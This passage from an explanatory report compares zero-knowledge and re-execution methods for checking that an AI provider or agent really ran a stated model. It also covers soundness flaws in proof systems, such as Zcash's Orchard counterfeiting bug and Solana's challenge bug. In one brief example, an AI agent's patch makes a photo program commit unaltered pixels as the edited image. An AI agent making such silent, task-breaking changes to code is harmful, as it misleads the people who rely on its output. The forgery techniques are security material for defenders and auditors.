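In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang used a system called zkLLM to prove a forward pass of a 13-billion-weight model, which took over 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proved an inference of GPT-2 in less than 25 seconds, about 185 times faster than an earlier system. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) objects that zkGPT implements only part of the work for a single token and that zkLLM concentrates on components such as softmax. Gailly and colleagues are promoting a competing system, but *zkAgent*, which presents another rival,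 makes a similar complaint.

NanoZK proves each layer of a model separately. The prover commits to the vectors between layers, and each proof shows that its layer started from the values at which the previous layer ended, so many machines can work at once. An early workshop abstract, *NANOZK*, announced proofs in 43 seconds "on GPT-2 scale transformers". That figure is misleading because it covers only the set-up and proof of one MLP step, as Wang's later paper makes clear, while GPT-2 has twelve layers, each with an attention step as well. Wang measured attention only up to a third of GPT-2's width, and complete layers only up to a sixth. The paper estimates about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or roughly 14 minutes for the whole model if one GPU does all the work. Several of the assumptions behind this projection come from other people's hardware.

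An auditor can also save time by checking only some of the layers, but then a change confined to the unchecked layers goes unnoticed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies this approach to models from GPT-2 up to Llama-2-70B, although the Llama-2-70B result comes from a single run with test parameters. In *OpenLLM*, Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) instead try to save engineering work by building proofs from reusable parts, one for each kind of operation, so that a new model design doesn't need a new proof system.

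DeepProve was a more complete advance because it covers every token of a generated reply. On ordinary server processors it proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a model with 270 million weights. These rates depend heavily on the length of the text, so they are a poor guide to how long a one-line reply would take to prove. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve's software on GPT-2 with only 16 tokens, and the proof took 104 seconds, or 6.5 seconds per token, compared with about a third of a second at DeepProve's best rate. The machines and settings differed, but much of the gap probably comes from work that doesn't grow with the text. In the *Bits Under ZK-LLM* experiments, going from 4 tokens to 32 raised the proving time only 1.8 times. Xia and colleagues likewise found that the work of opening the commitments to a model's fixed weights stayed nearly the same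 from 64 tokens to 2,048.

In August 2026 a start-up called Attestable claimed much higher speeds for Gemma 4 31B, a current open model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports the company's figure of 53 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for a sequence of about 16,000 tokens, or roughly five minutes in total. The company labels its results alpha and has not named the proof system behind them. It still had not released its code in November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Until it releases the code, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement or check that the proofs are sound.

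Anthropic published FlashProve's code on 2 November. The company tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100. According to Anthropic's report, an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve spends 39 minutes committing to the weights before the first proof, and this commitment covers about 16 million requests.

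FlashProve's speed figure includes the tokens that the model reads. By default, each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, which must be the one with the highest score. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check sampling and that a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short. Sable, released the same month, checks every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule, but it reveals information about the weights and its proofs are far larger.

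| System | Model and part proved | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13-billion-weight Llama 2, one pass over 2,048 tokens | one A100 GPU | 803 s | under 200 kB | – | Xia and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, one inference | server processor | 21.8 s | 101 kB | – | Xia and colleagues, Wang |
| NanoZK | one MLP step at GPT-2's width | one processor | 6.3 s, or 43 s with set-up | about 3.5 kB | 22 ms | Wang |
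| DeepProve | GPT-2, whole generated sequence | server processor | 0.34 s per token | – | 1 to 3.7 s | Gailly and colleagues |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512-token transcript | server processor | 0.40 s per token | – | 0.42 s | Wang and colleagues |
| Attestable (company's claim) | Gemma 4 31B, about 16,000 tokens | one H100 GPU | 53 tokens per second | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB | 0.16 to 0.65 s | noze |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 1,024 tokens read and one output token checked | one H100 GPU, 24 processor cores | 223 s for 24 requests | 18.8 MB per request | 17 s | Solberg, Help Net Security |
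| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens including a 16-token reply | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | Solberg |
| Sable | the same model, 16,384 tokens | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | Solberg |

The rows are hard to compare because the systems differ in hardware, security level and what they hide. The only checking time for zkLLM in these sources is for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B. Arbitrum Foundation's *The agent economy has a verification problem* gives it as 2.36 seconds, with a proving time of 388 seconds. Solberg divides proving time by the number of weights in use and the number of tokens. By that measure, both FlashProve and Sable's proofs of Qwen2.5-32B are roughly 50 times faster than zkLLM, though better GPUs account for part of the gain.

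A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the answer with Solberg's own integer software, and about 90 times as long as with a standard 8-bit server. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 to 94 times, measured against a server processing prompts, which GPUs do very efficiently. GPUs generate replies less efficiently because each token depends on the one before, so the overhead would be smaller relative to generating a long reply.

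The trading fund might find the price, storage and checking time acceptable. Suppose its agent uses an open model of this size, reads about 4,000 tokens per decision and makes four decisions an hour throughout the trading day, or about 1,640 a quarter. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents per proof, the fund would pay about $105 a quarter. The proofs would fill some 230 gigabytes, and one processor core could check them in under nine hours. But checking a Sable or FlashProve proof requires the prompt, which contains the fund's positions, so only someone allowed to see the positions, such as an auditor but not the investor, could do it. NanoZK's design can keep the prompt secret from the verifier, but Wang hasn't demonstrated it on a complete model even as large as GPT-2.

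### zkAgent: one proof for a whole run

A proof for each model reply would still not cover the tools. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) aims to prove an agent's entire run at once. It is meant to protect against a dishonest provider who runs the model and some of the tools, because a user can't see those steps even if she runs the agent program on her own laptop.

According to Wang and colleagues, earlier systems proved only the transformer's calculations for a single inference. zkAgent also proves the step that turns each token into a vector, the positional encoding that marks each token's place in the text, and the decoding step that picks the next token from the scores. These steps take little computing, but if the proof leaves them out, a provider could feed the transformer vectors that don't match the prompt, or report a token that the scores didn't select, even though every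 matrix multiplication in the proof is correct.

zkAgent's main saving comes from the causal mask, a rule that prevents a token from taking in information from later tokens. In the attention step, token $i$ receives a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ from the tokens up to and including itself:

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

A prover can recover the scores behind every token the model generated by running the finished transcript through the model once. In a 512-token transcript, for example, the model generated token 301 from the first 300 tokens. When the prover later runs all 512 tokens, the causal mask hides tokens 301 to 512 from the calculation at position 300, so that position produces the same scores as in the original run. The proof can then check each generated token against these scores. The user's words and the tool results don't need this check, because the model didn't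 generate them.

With a separate proof for every token, each covering all the text so far, the prover would have to process

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 512 = 131{,}328$$

tokens, about 256 times as many as in one pass. Wang and colleagues report that zkAgent proves a 512-token transcript 767 times faster than zkGPT, so the single pass could explain most of the improvement and leave a factor of about three for everything else.

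The argument holds only if the single pass gives exactly the same numbers as the original run, which careless quantisation would prevent. A common method sets the integer scale from the largest value in the input. If the integers run from −127 to 127 and the largest value among the first 300 tokens is 1.27, each unit stands for 0.01, and a value of 0.94 becomes 94. If a later token produces a value of 12.7, each unit has to stand for 0.1, and the same 0.94 becomes 9, which stands for 0.9. The later token has changed an earlier calculation despite the mask, and the model might now prefer a different token at position 300. An honest provider could therefore fail the check, and a dishonest one could choose later text to influence which earlier tokens the proof accepts.

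A scale that engineers fix in advance from sample texts avoids this, but an unusual prompt may produce a value too large for it, and then the provider can't prove an honest answer. zkAgent derives its scales from the weights, so they don't depend on the input, and Wang and colleagues say that an honest prover succeeds on every input. Such scales are possible because the weights limit how large a result can get. If $w$ is a row of weights and $x$ is a vector whose length the model has already normalised, then

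$$|w \cdot x| \le \|w\|\,\|x\|$$

for every possible prompt. The price is precision, since a scale that leaves room for the worst case wastes part of its range on ordinary text. Sable deals with the problem differently and gives each token's values a scale of their own.

A subproof covers each tool result. For a reply from a website, the subproof comes from a notarised connection and shows what the server sent. For a program that the provider runs itself, such as a calculator or a code checker, a zkVM proves that the program produced the result. The main proof ties each tool result in the transcript to its subproof, and the user receives one proof for the entire run. This prevents the provider from replacing a price sent by an exchange with an invented one before it reaches the model.

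Proving a 512-token GPT-2 transcript takes almost three and a half minutes, at 0.40 seconds per token. Checking the proof takes 0.42 seconds, compared with 4,361 seconds for zkGPT's proofs of the same transcript. Xia and colleagues report that the proving time falls to about 0.30 seconds per token in a later version of the paper.

Wang and colleagues also proved what they call a real-world run of a coding assistant in 99.74 seconds, and verifying the proof took 0.28 seconds. Their abstract doesn't name the model, but GPT-2 is the only one that Xia and colleagues list for zkAgent. At 0.40 seconds per token, that proving time would cover about 250 tokens of GPT-2, less than a page of code, even if the tool subproofs took no time. GPT-2 cannot do a coding assistant's job, so if it was the model, the result demonstrates the method on a coding assistant's transcript but gives little indication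 of how long proving a useful assistant's run would take. Wang and colleagues submitted the preprint to USENIX Security, a leading conference in the field.

### What deployed agents would need

Transcript length is now a bigger obstacle than model size. Sable and FlashProve handle models hundreds or thousands of times larger than GPT-2, but an agent's transcript grows with every web page or file it reads. Gemma 4 31B accepts 256,000 tokens, sixteen times as many as Attestable's prover, and FlashProve stops at 1,024. Sable ran out of GPU memory when Solberg tried 32,000. The work per token rises with length because every token attends to all the earlier ones. Sable took 1.57 times as long for one sequence of 16,384 tokens as for four sequences of 4,096.

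No system has yet combined proofs of tool use with support for large models. zkAgent covers tools, but its published results cover only GPT-2, and the systems for large models prove replies without tools. In principle, an engineer could attach zkAgent's subproofs to a prover like Sable, which already checks a whole sequence in one pass.

The proof also concerns the integer model, but providers normally serve a floating-point one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving against FlashProve's integer model, and none had the integer model's top choice at every position. This is expected given Anthropic's finding, cited by Solberg, that the two versions prefer different tokens at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one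 in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if the differences were independent. So a provider can't serve its usual model and add a strict proof afterwards.

FlashProve has an optional rule that accepts some tokens other than the model's top choice. With this rule, more replies from honest providers would pass, but a provider would also gain some freedom to choose among the accepted tokens. In the fund's case, the provider might be able to choose between "buy" and "sell".

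In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) claims to remove the conflict by proving ordinary floating-point serving, including random sampling. The system sets limits on the rounding at each operation instead of fixing every rounding step. Song reports no false rejections in millions of test calculations on five models, which suggests that honest servers would pass. These tests don't show how far a dishonest server could shift the final answer by using the full allowance at every step. Song also reports machine-checked soundness proofs, but Song is one independent researcher, and outside experts would need to examine what those proofs establish.

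A fund that rents a closed model cannot prove the model's outputs itself, even with a perfect prover, because a proof requires the weights. The trading agent that Grigor and colleagues built, for example, gets its decisions from Claude Haiku 4.5, and only Anthropic has that model's weights. Ticong notes that Anthropic has announced no plan to use FlashProve in its commercial Claude services and describes the code as an unmaintained research artifact. A provider would have to pay for extra GPUs, serve the integer model or accept looser checks, and reveal its model's architecture, because FlashProve conceals only the weights. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might leak information about the weights. Customers who need proofs could instead use open models, whose outputs any host can prove.

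If the provider of a closed model did supply proofs, they would show that its answers came from the weights it had committed to, but not that those weights made a good model or even a large one. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) describes how a provider could advertise a big architecture and commit to weights that leave most of it idle. The provider would do only a small model's computation but charge for a large one, and every proof would still be valid. This doesn't work with an open model, because anyone can inspect its weights. For a closed model, an independent evaluator could test its abilities and demand a proof with every answer. Customers could then check that their own proofs use the same commitment, which would mean that their answers came from the weights the evaluator tested.

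## How proof systems fail

Anyone who relies on a proof must trust not only the mathematics but also the people who wrote the equations, the software that makes and checks the proofs, and whoever set that software up. Advocates often promise otherwise, in a pitch that Rekt News' *Default Settings* (2026) sums up as "you don't have to trust the team. Just check the math." Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 security flaws found in proof systems between 2018 and 2024, of which 124 could have let a dishonest prover get a false statement accepted.

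Chaliasos and colleagues examined flaws in SNARKs, a broad family of short proofs that can be checked without exchanging messages with the prover. Ninety-nine of the flaws were in circuits, the constraints that describe a program. Another 23 were in the software that produces and checks proofs, 13 in the applications around it and 6 in compilers. Most of the cases came from published audits, and many didn't include a working attack. The counts therefore show which mistakes auditors find, but don't measure how often proofs fail in use.

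### Constraints that nobody wrote

Suppose the mandate allows 100 units of an ordinary security and 500 of a government bond. For each holding, the circuit has a value $b$ that should be 1 for a government bond and 0 for anything else. Two of its lines are

$$\text{limit} = 100 + 400b$$

$$b(b-1) = 0$$

and another line forces $b$ to be 0 unless the security is a government bond. If the programmer forgets the line $b(b-1)=0$, the fund can set $b$ to 10 for a bond and give itself a limit of 4,100. The investor's check still passes. Ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake, because the official software always sets $b$ to 0 or 1. A cheat runs different software, and then only the constraints can stop him.

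A circuit programmer has to calculate each value and also write constraints that rule out every wrong one. In the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, 95 of the 99 circuit flaws were missing or weak constraints. The most common cause of circuit flaws, with 34 cases, was incorrectly translating ordinary program logic into equations. In 25 cases nobody had constrained an input, sometimes because the programmer expected another part of the system to do it.

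Such a mistake can be as small as using the wrong operator. In Circom, a popular language for writing circuits, `<==` assigns a value and constrains it, while `=` only assigns it. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* reports that in 2019 a misplaced `=` in a shared library could have let a thief empty Tornado Cash, a service for private cryptocurrency payments.

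### Four years of possible counterfeits

The most serious case since the survey is in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. In May 2022 its developers opened a pool of private coins called Orchard. Anyone who spends an Orchard coin has to reveal a serial number, the nullifier, and the network refuses a nullifier it has seen before. This stops double-spending only if each coin has exactly one nullifier. The circuit was supposed to guarantee that, partly through the equation

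$$P = k \cdot G$$

where $P$ and $G$ are points on an elliptic curve that belong to the address holding the coin, and $k$ comes from the owner's secret keys.

The circuit did this multiplication in a loop. According to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026), it required every round to use the same starting point but did not require that point to be $G$. An attacker could therefore choose a starting point that made a false $k$ satisfy the equation, get a new nullifier for the same coin, and spend it again. The fix added one equality constraint to the first round of the loop.

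Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released the day before. Shielded Labs, a non-profit, had hired him to look for such flaws. On a private test network, his attack produced unlimited counterfeit coins. In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) write that cryptography alone cannot show whether anyone had done the same on the real network, because Orchard hides the information that would reveal counterfeiting. They think it unlikely, since many expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years. BlockSec adds that audits with older AI models had missed it too.

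Zcash did have a safeguard, the turnstile, which counts the coins entering and leaving each pool and blocks withdrawals that would take out more than went in. The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports the Zcash Foundation's view that an attacker could have spent coins twice inside Orchard but could not have increased the total supply. The last people to withdraw from the pool could still lose their coins. BlockSec explains that an attacker could withdraw fake coins in small amounts, and the shortfall would appear only when honest owners together tried to withdraw more than remained.

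The fund's investor has no turnstile to expose a false proof. If the fund exploits a similar flaw to prove falsely that every position was within limits, she won't notice unless somebody compares the proof with the broker's records.

### Errors in the virtual machine and the compiler

The designers of a zkVM write its constraints once for all programs, so a mistake in them can affect every program that runs on it. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) describes a tool that tested six zkVMs automatically. The tool builds pairs of programs that must give the same result, merges each pair into one program with a known output, and runs it in the zkVM while injecting faults. This can reveal constraints too weak to reject a wrong run, or incompleteness, a less dangerous problem in which the zkVM rejects a correct run. The tests found eleven such bugs in three of the zkVMs. One was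 in RISC Zero, which auditors had already examined, and earned a $50,000 bounty.

*Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports that a newer testing tool, BEAK, found 14 previously unknown flaws in zkVMs already in use. The developers have confirmed and patched all of them. Researchers keep finding these bugs before thieves do, which is encouraging, but new ones still turn up after years of professional attention.

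Proofs can also fail when a sound zkVM runs an unsound library. Chaliasos and Pham (2026), in *AI meets Cryptography 2*, describe a library for the zkVM OpenVM that took a helper value from the prover without checking it properly, so a dishonest prover could have forged proofs for a whole class of cryptographic equations. Their firm's AI auditor found the flaw, and people confirmed it. The flaw affected only programs that used this library.

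All of this depends on the compiler, which turns source code into the instructions that the zkVM proves. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) studies compiler bugs that change what a program does. In one example, an AI agent patched the source code of an application that edits a signed photograph. The program then ran with a darkening strength of zero and committed the original pixels as the darkened image. A reproducible build does not protect the investor from this, because she would compile the same source with the same faulty compiler and get the same program commitment $C_P$. Such accidents may be rare, since earlier research found that known compiler bugs seldom changed how ordinary software behaved. But a fund that knew of such a bug could write its source code to trigger it.

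### Questions that a cheat can predict

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir method usually treat its hash as a random function, but a real hash function is a short program that anyone can run inside another program. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) exploits this to attack a standard proof system based on the GKR protocol.

A prover normally has to fix its message before it can learn the question, which is derived from a hash of that message. In the attack by Khovratovich and colleagues, the program being proved computes the hash itself, so it can adjust its values to suit the question. For any program and any false answer, an attacker can construct a second program that gives the same results as the original on every input, and a proof that passes verification even though it attributes the false answer to the second program.

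This attack works only if the cheat can choose the program. If the investor's own engineers wrote the mandate check, the fund cannot use it. If the fund wrote the check and it contains a copy of the proof system's hash function, the investor's engineers should ask why. There can be an innocent reason. Some systems shorten a long proof by proving that a verifier accepted it, and a program that does this has to include the hash function.

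Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* calls the vulnerable situations "still highly contrived" and does not expect a practical break. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) is more critical of idealised hash functions, which can make cryptographers confident in schemes that are completely insecure in practice. These views are compatible, because the result gives the investor no reason to think that anyone forged a proof against her, but it leaves such a system without a general security proof for Fiat–Shamir that covers every program.

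The flaws on Solana, a large public blockchain, were ordinary coding mistakes. Its confidential transfers encrypt the amounts and use proofs to show that the sums are right. The sender must prove that the fee is either the correct percentage or the maximum charge, without revealing which. The programmers had left a number chosen by the sender out of the hash that generates the proof's challenge, so a dishonest sender could see the challenge before choosing the number. According to zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program*, the sender could then have created or destroyed tokens at will.

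After the firm reported this in June 2025, Solana's developers paused confidential transfers and later switched off the program that checked the proofs. Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) describes a flaw from April, already fixed by then, that also let an attacker construct arbitrary proofs. The developers know of no attack that used either flaw. A separate audit, zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers*, found that parts of the software library still left pieces of the statement out of the hash when developers used those parts separately.

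Implementation flaws sometimes originate in the papers that programmers work from. Chaliasos and colleagues trace one group of Fiat–Shamir flaws, known as Frozen Heart, to incomplete descriptions in the original publications.

### A setup step that nobody ran

In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK. According to zkSecurity, the first two known exploits of live systems occurred within days of each other in early 2026, and neither relied on a subtle circuit bug.

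Veil, a pool for private payments, and Foom, a lottery, both used Groth16, a proof system that produces very short proofs but requires a setup with secret random numbers. In the second of the setup's two stages, developers replace a placeholder in the verification key with a random value. Until they do, two values that have to be independent are identical, and anyone can forge a proof from public information. The developers of both Veil and Foom skipped the second stage.

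A thief took Veil's entire balance of 2.9 ETH, about $5,000, in 29 small withdrawals. Friendly hackers then emptied Foom before a thief could. zkSecurity puts the rescued funds at about $1.4 or $1.5 million, while Rekt News puts them at $2.26 million. One rescuer kept $320,000 under a bounty Foom had advertised, according to Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof*.

Anybody could have caught the mistake by comparing two entries in the published verification key. Another firm scanned many blockchains for the same pattern and found no other such key protecting significant funds. zkSecurity admits that auditors often don't see how a project deploys its software, so a circuit can pass an audit and then go live with the placeholder still in it. With a key like Foom's, the investor's computer would accept whatever the fund claimed, so she should have her own engineers check the verification key and not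 simply download it from the fund.

### Mathematics that turned out to be false

Some security claims also relied on unproven mathematics. Hash-based proof systems add redundancy to the prover's data by encoding it with an error-correcting code. This is usually a Reed–Solomon code, which lists a polynomial's values at more points than are needed to determine it. The verifier then checks random positions in the encoded data to test whether it is close to a valid encoding.

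Let $\rho$ be the original length divided by the encoded length, so that $\rho = 1/2$ means a table twice as long as the data. The verifier wants to reject any table that differs from every valid encoding in more than a fraction $\delta$ of its places. In simplified form, one random look misses the errors with probability at most $1-\delta$, and $t$ looks all miss them with probability at most

$$(1-\delta)^t$$

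A larger $\delta$ needs fewer looks and so gives a shorter proof. Mathematicians had proved the test secure for $\delta$ up to about $1-\sqrt{\rho}$. Many projects relied on the proximity gaps conjecture, assuming that the test remained secure almost up to $1-\rho$. With $\rho = 1/2$, each look adds half a bit of security at the proven limit and a full bit at the conjectured one. To claim 100 bits, a designer therefore needs 200 looks at the proven limit but only 100 at the conjectured one.

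Several papers published within a week in November 2025 showed that the conjecture fails for some of these settings. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved versions of it that support the security or efficiency of FRI, STIR and WHIR, three tests used in many current proof systems. Researchers at StarkWare, a company whose founders helped develop FRI, published related results in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*.

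Projects can adapt to this with modest changes, although commentators called it a huge blow. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, estimates that a project can move to the nearest settings that remain plausible by making its proofs 2–3% larger. Moving to settings that mathematicians have proved secure roughly doubles the size of the proofs and the time to check them, but hardly changes the prover's work. Whether the settings in between are safe depends on an open problem in coding theory. Designers might avoid the problem by changing the code, because *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) proves that a close relative of the Reed–Solomon code has the property they had hoped for. The podcast Zero Knowledge discusses the move towards proven security and the $1 million Proximity Prize for progress on the open problem.

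If a company tells an investor that a false proof has a $2^{-100}$ chance of passing, she should ask whether that number comes from a theorem or a conjecture.

Other assumptions may fail later. In November 2026, a team of Zcash developers urged owners to move about 400,000 coins out of an older pool called Sapling, whose proofs depend on elliptic-curve pairings. A future quantum computer or mathematical advance might let attackers forge those proofs. CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026) reports that no working attack exists and that the team calls a practical break highly speculative.

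### Audits, machine-checked proofs and second provers

Audits found 101 of the 141 flaws in the 2024 survey, but the survey doesn't measure how many flaws audits miss. Four years of audits failed to catch the missing constraint in Orchard. AI models have made searching for flaws much easier, for attackers as well as defenders.

Formal verification aims to prove that a system has no bugs of a specified kind left to find. After the Orchard flaw, Zcash's developers set out to prove in Lean that their circuit allowed no undetectable counterfeiting. The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reports the developers' claim that AI had cut such work from years to weeks. A proof protects Zcash only if the verified circuit is the same as the one in use.

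zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* gives an example of how they can differ. One of Orchard's components, a circuit for a hash function called Sinsemilla, is unsound if the message is empty. The language models that translated it into Lean could not prove it sound, so they wrote a version that accepts only non-empty messages, and that version passed. Orchard's main circuit never hashes an empty message, so the flaw did no harm there, and zkSecurity believes that its process would very probably have exposed any gap in the circuit as a whole. But somebody who reused the original component elsewhere, on the strength of the machine-checked proof, could be in trouble.

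Other verification projects cover different parts of a system. StarkWare, for example, has verified the rules of a private payment pool (*Formal Verification of the STRK20 Privacy Pool*, 2026). A buyer of a "formally verified" product needs to know which of its layers the theorem covers.

The investor could also demand two proofs of the same result from independently written zkVMs. To pass off a false result, the fund would then need a flaw in each zkVM that let it prove that same result. The second proof would add little computation for a short mandate check, but a lot for a language model. The two zkVMs may also share a compiler or a library, and a bug there could undermine both proofs.

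Some blockchain systems limit the damage by letting only authorised parties submit proofs, according to Chaliasos and colleagues. This cannot help the investor, because the fund would be the authorised prover.

### Soundness bugs and stolen attestation keys

A soundness bug and a stolen attestation key differ in who can exploit them and in what the investor can do afterwards.

| | Soundness bug | Stolen attestation key |
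|---|---|---|
| Who can exploit it? | Any prover who knows of the bug, from anywhere | Anyone with a copy of the key, but extracting it requires access to a machine |
| What can they forge? | Anything from one kind of equation to any statement, depending on the bug | A report for any software |
| Would anyone notice? | Often not, especially if the proof hides the data | Often not |
| Does it expose secrets? | Usually not | Yes, if somebody sends them to a false enclave |
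| Can an honest fund replace old evidence? | Yes, if it kept the data behind its commitments | No |
| What is the repair? | New software and usually a new verification key for everyone | Revoking the key, although the hardware weakness may remain |

An exploit for a soundness bug spreads more easily than a physical attack on a TEE. Once somebody publishes the exploit, every dishonest prover with the same software can use it without extra work or equipment, whereas TEE.fail requires a soldering iron and a machine to open. Someone who buys a stolen key needs neither, but the key stops working once the manufacturer revokes it.

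The investor can recheck past answers more easily if she relied on proofs rather than attestation. Suppose she learns in October that the circuit the fund used all summer lacked a constraint. She can't tell from her saved proofs whether the fund cheated, because a proof of a false answer could also have satisfied the old constraints. But if she also has the fund's commitments to its positions, as she does here, she can ask it to prove the same answers again with the corrected circuit. If the bug did not affect the commitments themselves, the fund cannot substitute other positions, so it will succeed only if the old answers were true. The fund must still have the data, and if it claims to have lost it, she will find that hard to disprove. A new attestation report would not let her recheck the old answers, because it cannot show which software a machine had loaded on a particular day in July.

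Zcash's developers could not ask the anonymous users of the past four years to prove their payments again. They first froze Orchard, partly because an immediate patch would have shown attackers where to look, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Zcash Orchard fix closes double-spending vulnerability* (2026). They replaced the verification key on 3 June, five days after Hornby's discovery, and in July they opened a new pool called Ironwood. Coins moving there from Orchard have to pass the turnstile, which limits how many coins leave Orchard but cannot distinguish counterfeit coins from real ones. A counterfeiter who moved early could therefore have left an honest owner's coins stuck in Orchard. Galaxy's *Zcash Ironwood Upgrade* overstates the protection when it says that any counterfeits are now "permanently quarantined".

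Even so, everyone who checks Orchard proofs got a corrected verifier within a week, without replacing any machines, whereas no update can fix TEE.fail.

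## Re-execution, spot checks and notarised connections

The simplest way to check a computation is to run it again. If the fund's agent uses an open model, an auditor with a suitable GPU can give the same prompt to the same model and compare the replies. This requires no enclave or proof system, but somebody other than the fund has to see the prompt and pay for the second run. The replies may also be hard to compare, because two computers often give slightly different answers even when both run the model correctly.

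### Majorities and referees

An investor without a GPU could ask several companies to run the model and accept the most common reply, but she has to assume that most of them are honest. If she asks seven companies, she pays seven times as much as she would for one, and four that collude can outvote the other three.

With a method called refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described in 2013, one honest company is enough. Suppose an honest company and a dishonest one report different replies. Divide the computation into $n$ small steps. Let $s_i$ be the honest company's data after step $i$, and $s'_i$ the data that the dishonest company claims. Both start from the same weights and prompt, but they end differently:

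$$s_0 = s'_0, \qquad s_n \ne s'_n$$

At some step in between, the two companies must start with the same data and get different results. The investor, acting as referee, can find that step by asking both for a hash of their data at the halfway point. If the hashes match, she searches the second half. Otherwise, she searches the first. She keeps halving the range until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a computation with a million steps. Then she recomputes that step.

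Whatever hashes the dishonest company sends, after every round the two companies still agree at the start of the remaining stretch and disagree at its end. The search therefore always ends at a single step where they disagree about the result and the honest company is right. If nine companies lie, the honest one would lose a majority vote, but it can still win by disputing their results one company at a time.

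*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to neural networks. Each step is a whole operation on the model's data, such as a matrix multiplication. Each company sends hashes that cover the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee looks for the first mismatch. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, she consults the agreed description of the model. If they disagree about an input, she asks for a short proof of where it came from. She runs the operation herself only if they agree on the inputs but disagree on the output, and doing so takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

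The guarantee does not hold if all the companies are dishonest. If they tell the same lie, there is no dispute, and if they tell different lies, the referee accepts one of them. Arun and colleagues also warn that companies may share a fault, for instance because they rent space in the same data centre. The trading fund would have to show its positions to every company involved.

Running the model a second time for every reply takes a lot of computation, so some systems rerun it only when somebody objects. In *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025), the provider puts up a deposit and posts a commitment to its result. The result becomes final after a fixed period unless a challenger reruns the model and starts a dispute. An honest provider normally runs the model only once.

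The investor now relies on at least one honest challenger with access to the data, a GPU comparable to the provider's and a reason to keep checking. The last condition is hard to meet, because a challenger who never finds cheating spends money on reruns and wins nothing. A successful challenge also can't undo a trade. The fund could hold each order until the challenge period ends, but the price may have moved by then.

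### Why honest reruns disagree

The referee's argument requires each step to have exactly one right result. But floating-point results depend on the order of the additions, and GPU routines can change that order with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server handles together. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed in September 2025 that this is the main reason models give varying answers even when they always pick the token with the highest score.

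Even with an agreed random seed, re-execution may not reproduce the output, because the scores from which the server draws each token can change with the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). *Vosti* (2026) adds that the surrounding software can also affect the output, because the server may reuse its earlier calculations for part of a prompt or redo them.

One remedy is to rewrite the GPU routines so they add numbers in the same order for every batch. *CoRun* (2026) finds that such routines can cut a server's throughput by up to 74%, and proposes controlling how the server schedules requests instead. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the batch size and the shape of the calculation for each installation, so that standard routines give exactly the same results each time. A third system, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, then checks it against the reproducible version and goes back if the two differ.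 According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, LLM-42's overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need reproducible answers, which would suit a fund that needs them only for trading decisions.

A challenger may also have a different kind of GPU. RepOps, a software library by Arun and colleagues, makes different GPUs add in the same order. A GPU can still compute the entries of a matrix product in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. RepOps increased the running time of a 1-billion-weight Llama model by 58% on an A100 and by 218% on a T4, a much smaller GPU. It about doubled the running time of an 8-billion-weight model. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, while companies usually serve large models at lower precision and often on several GPUs.

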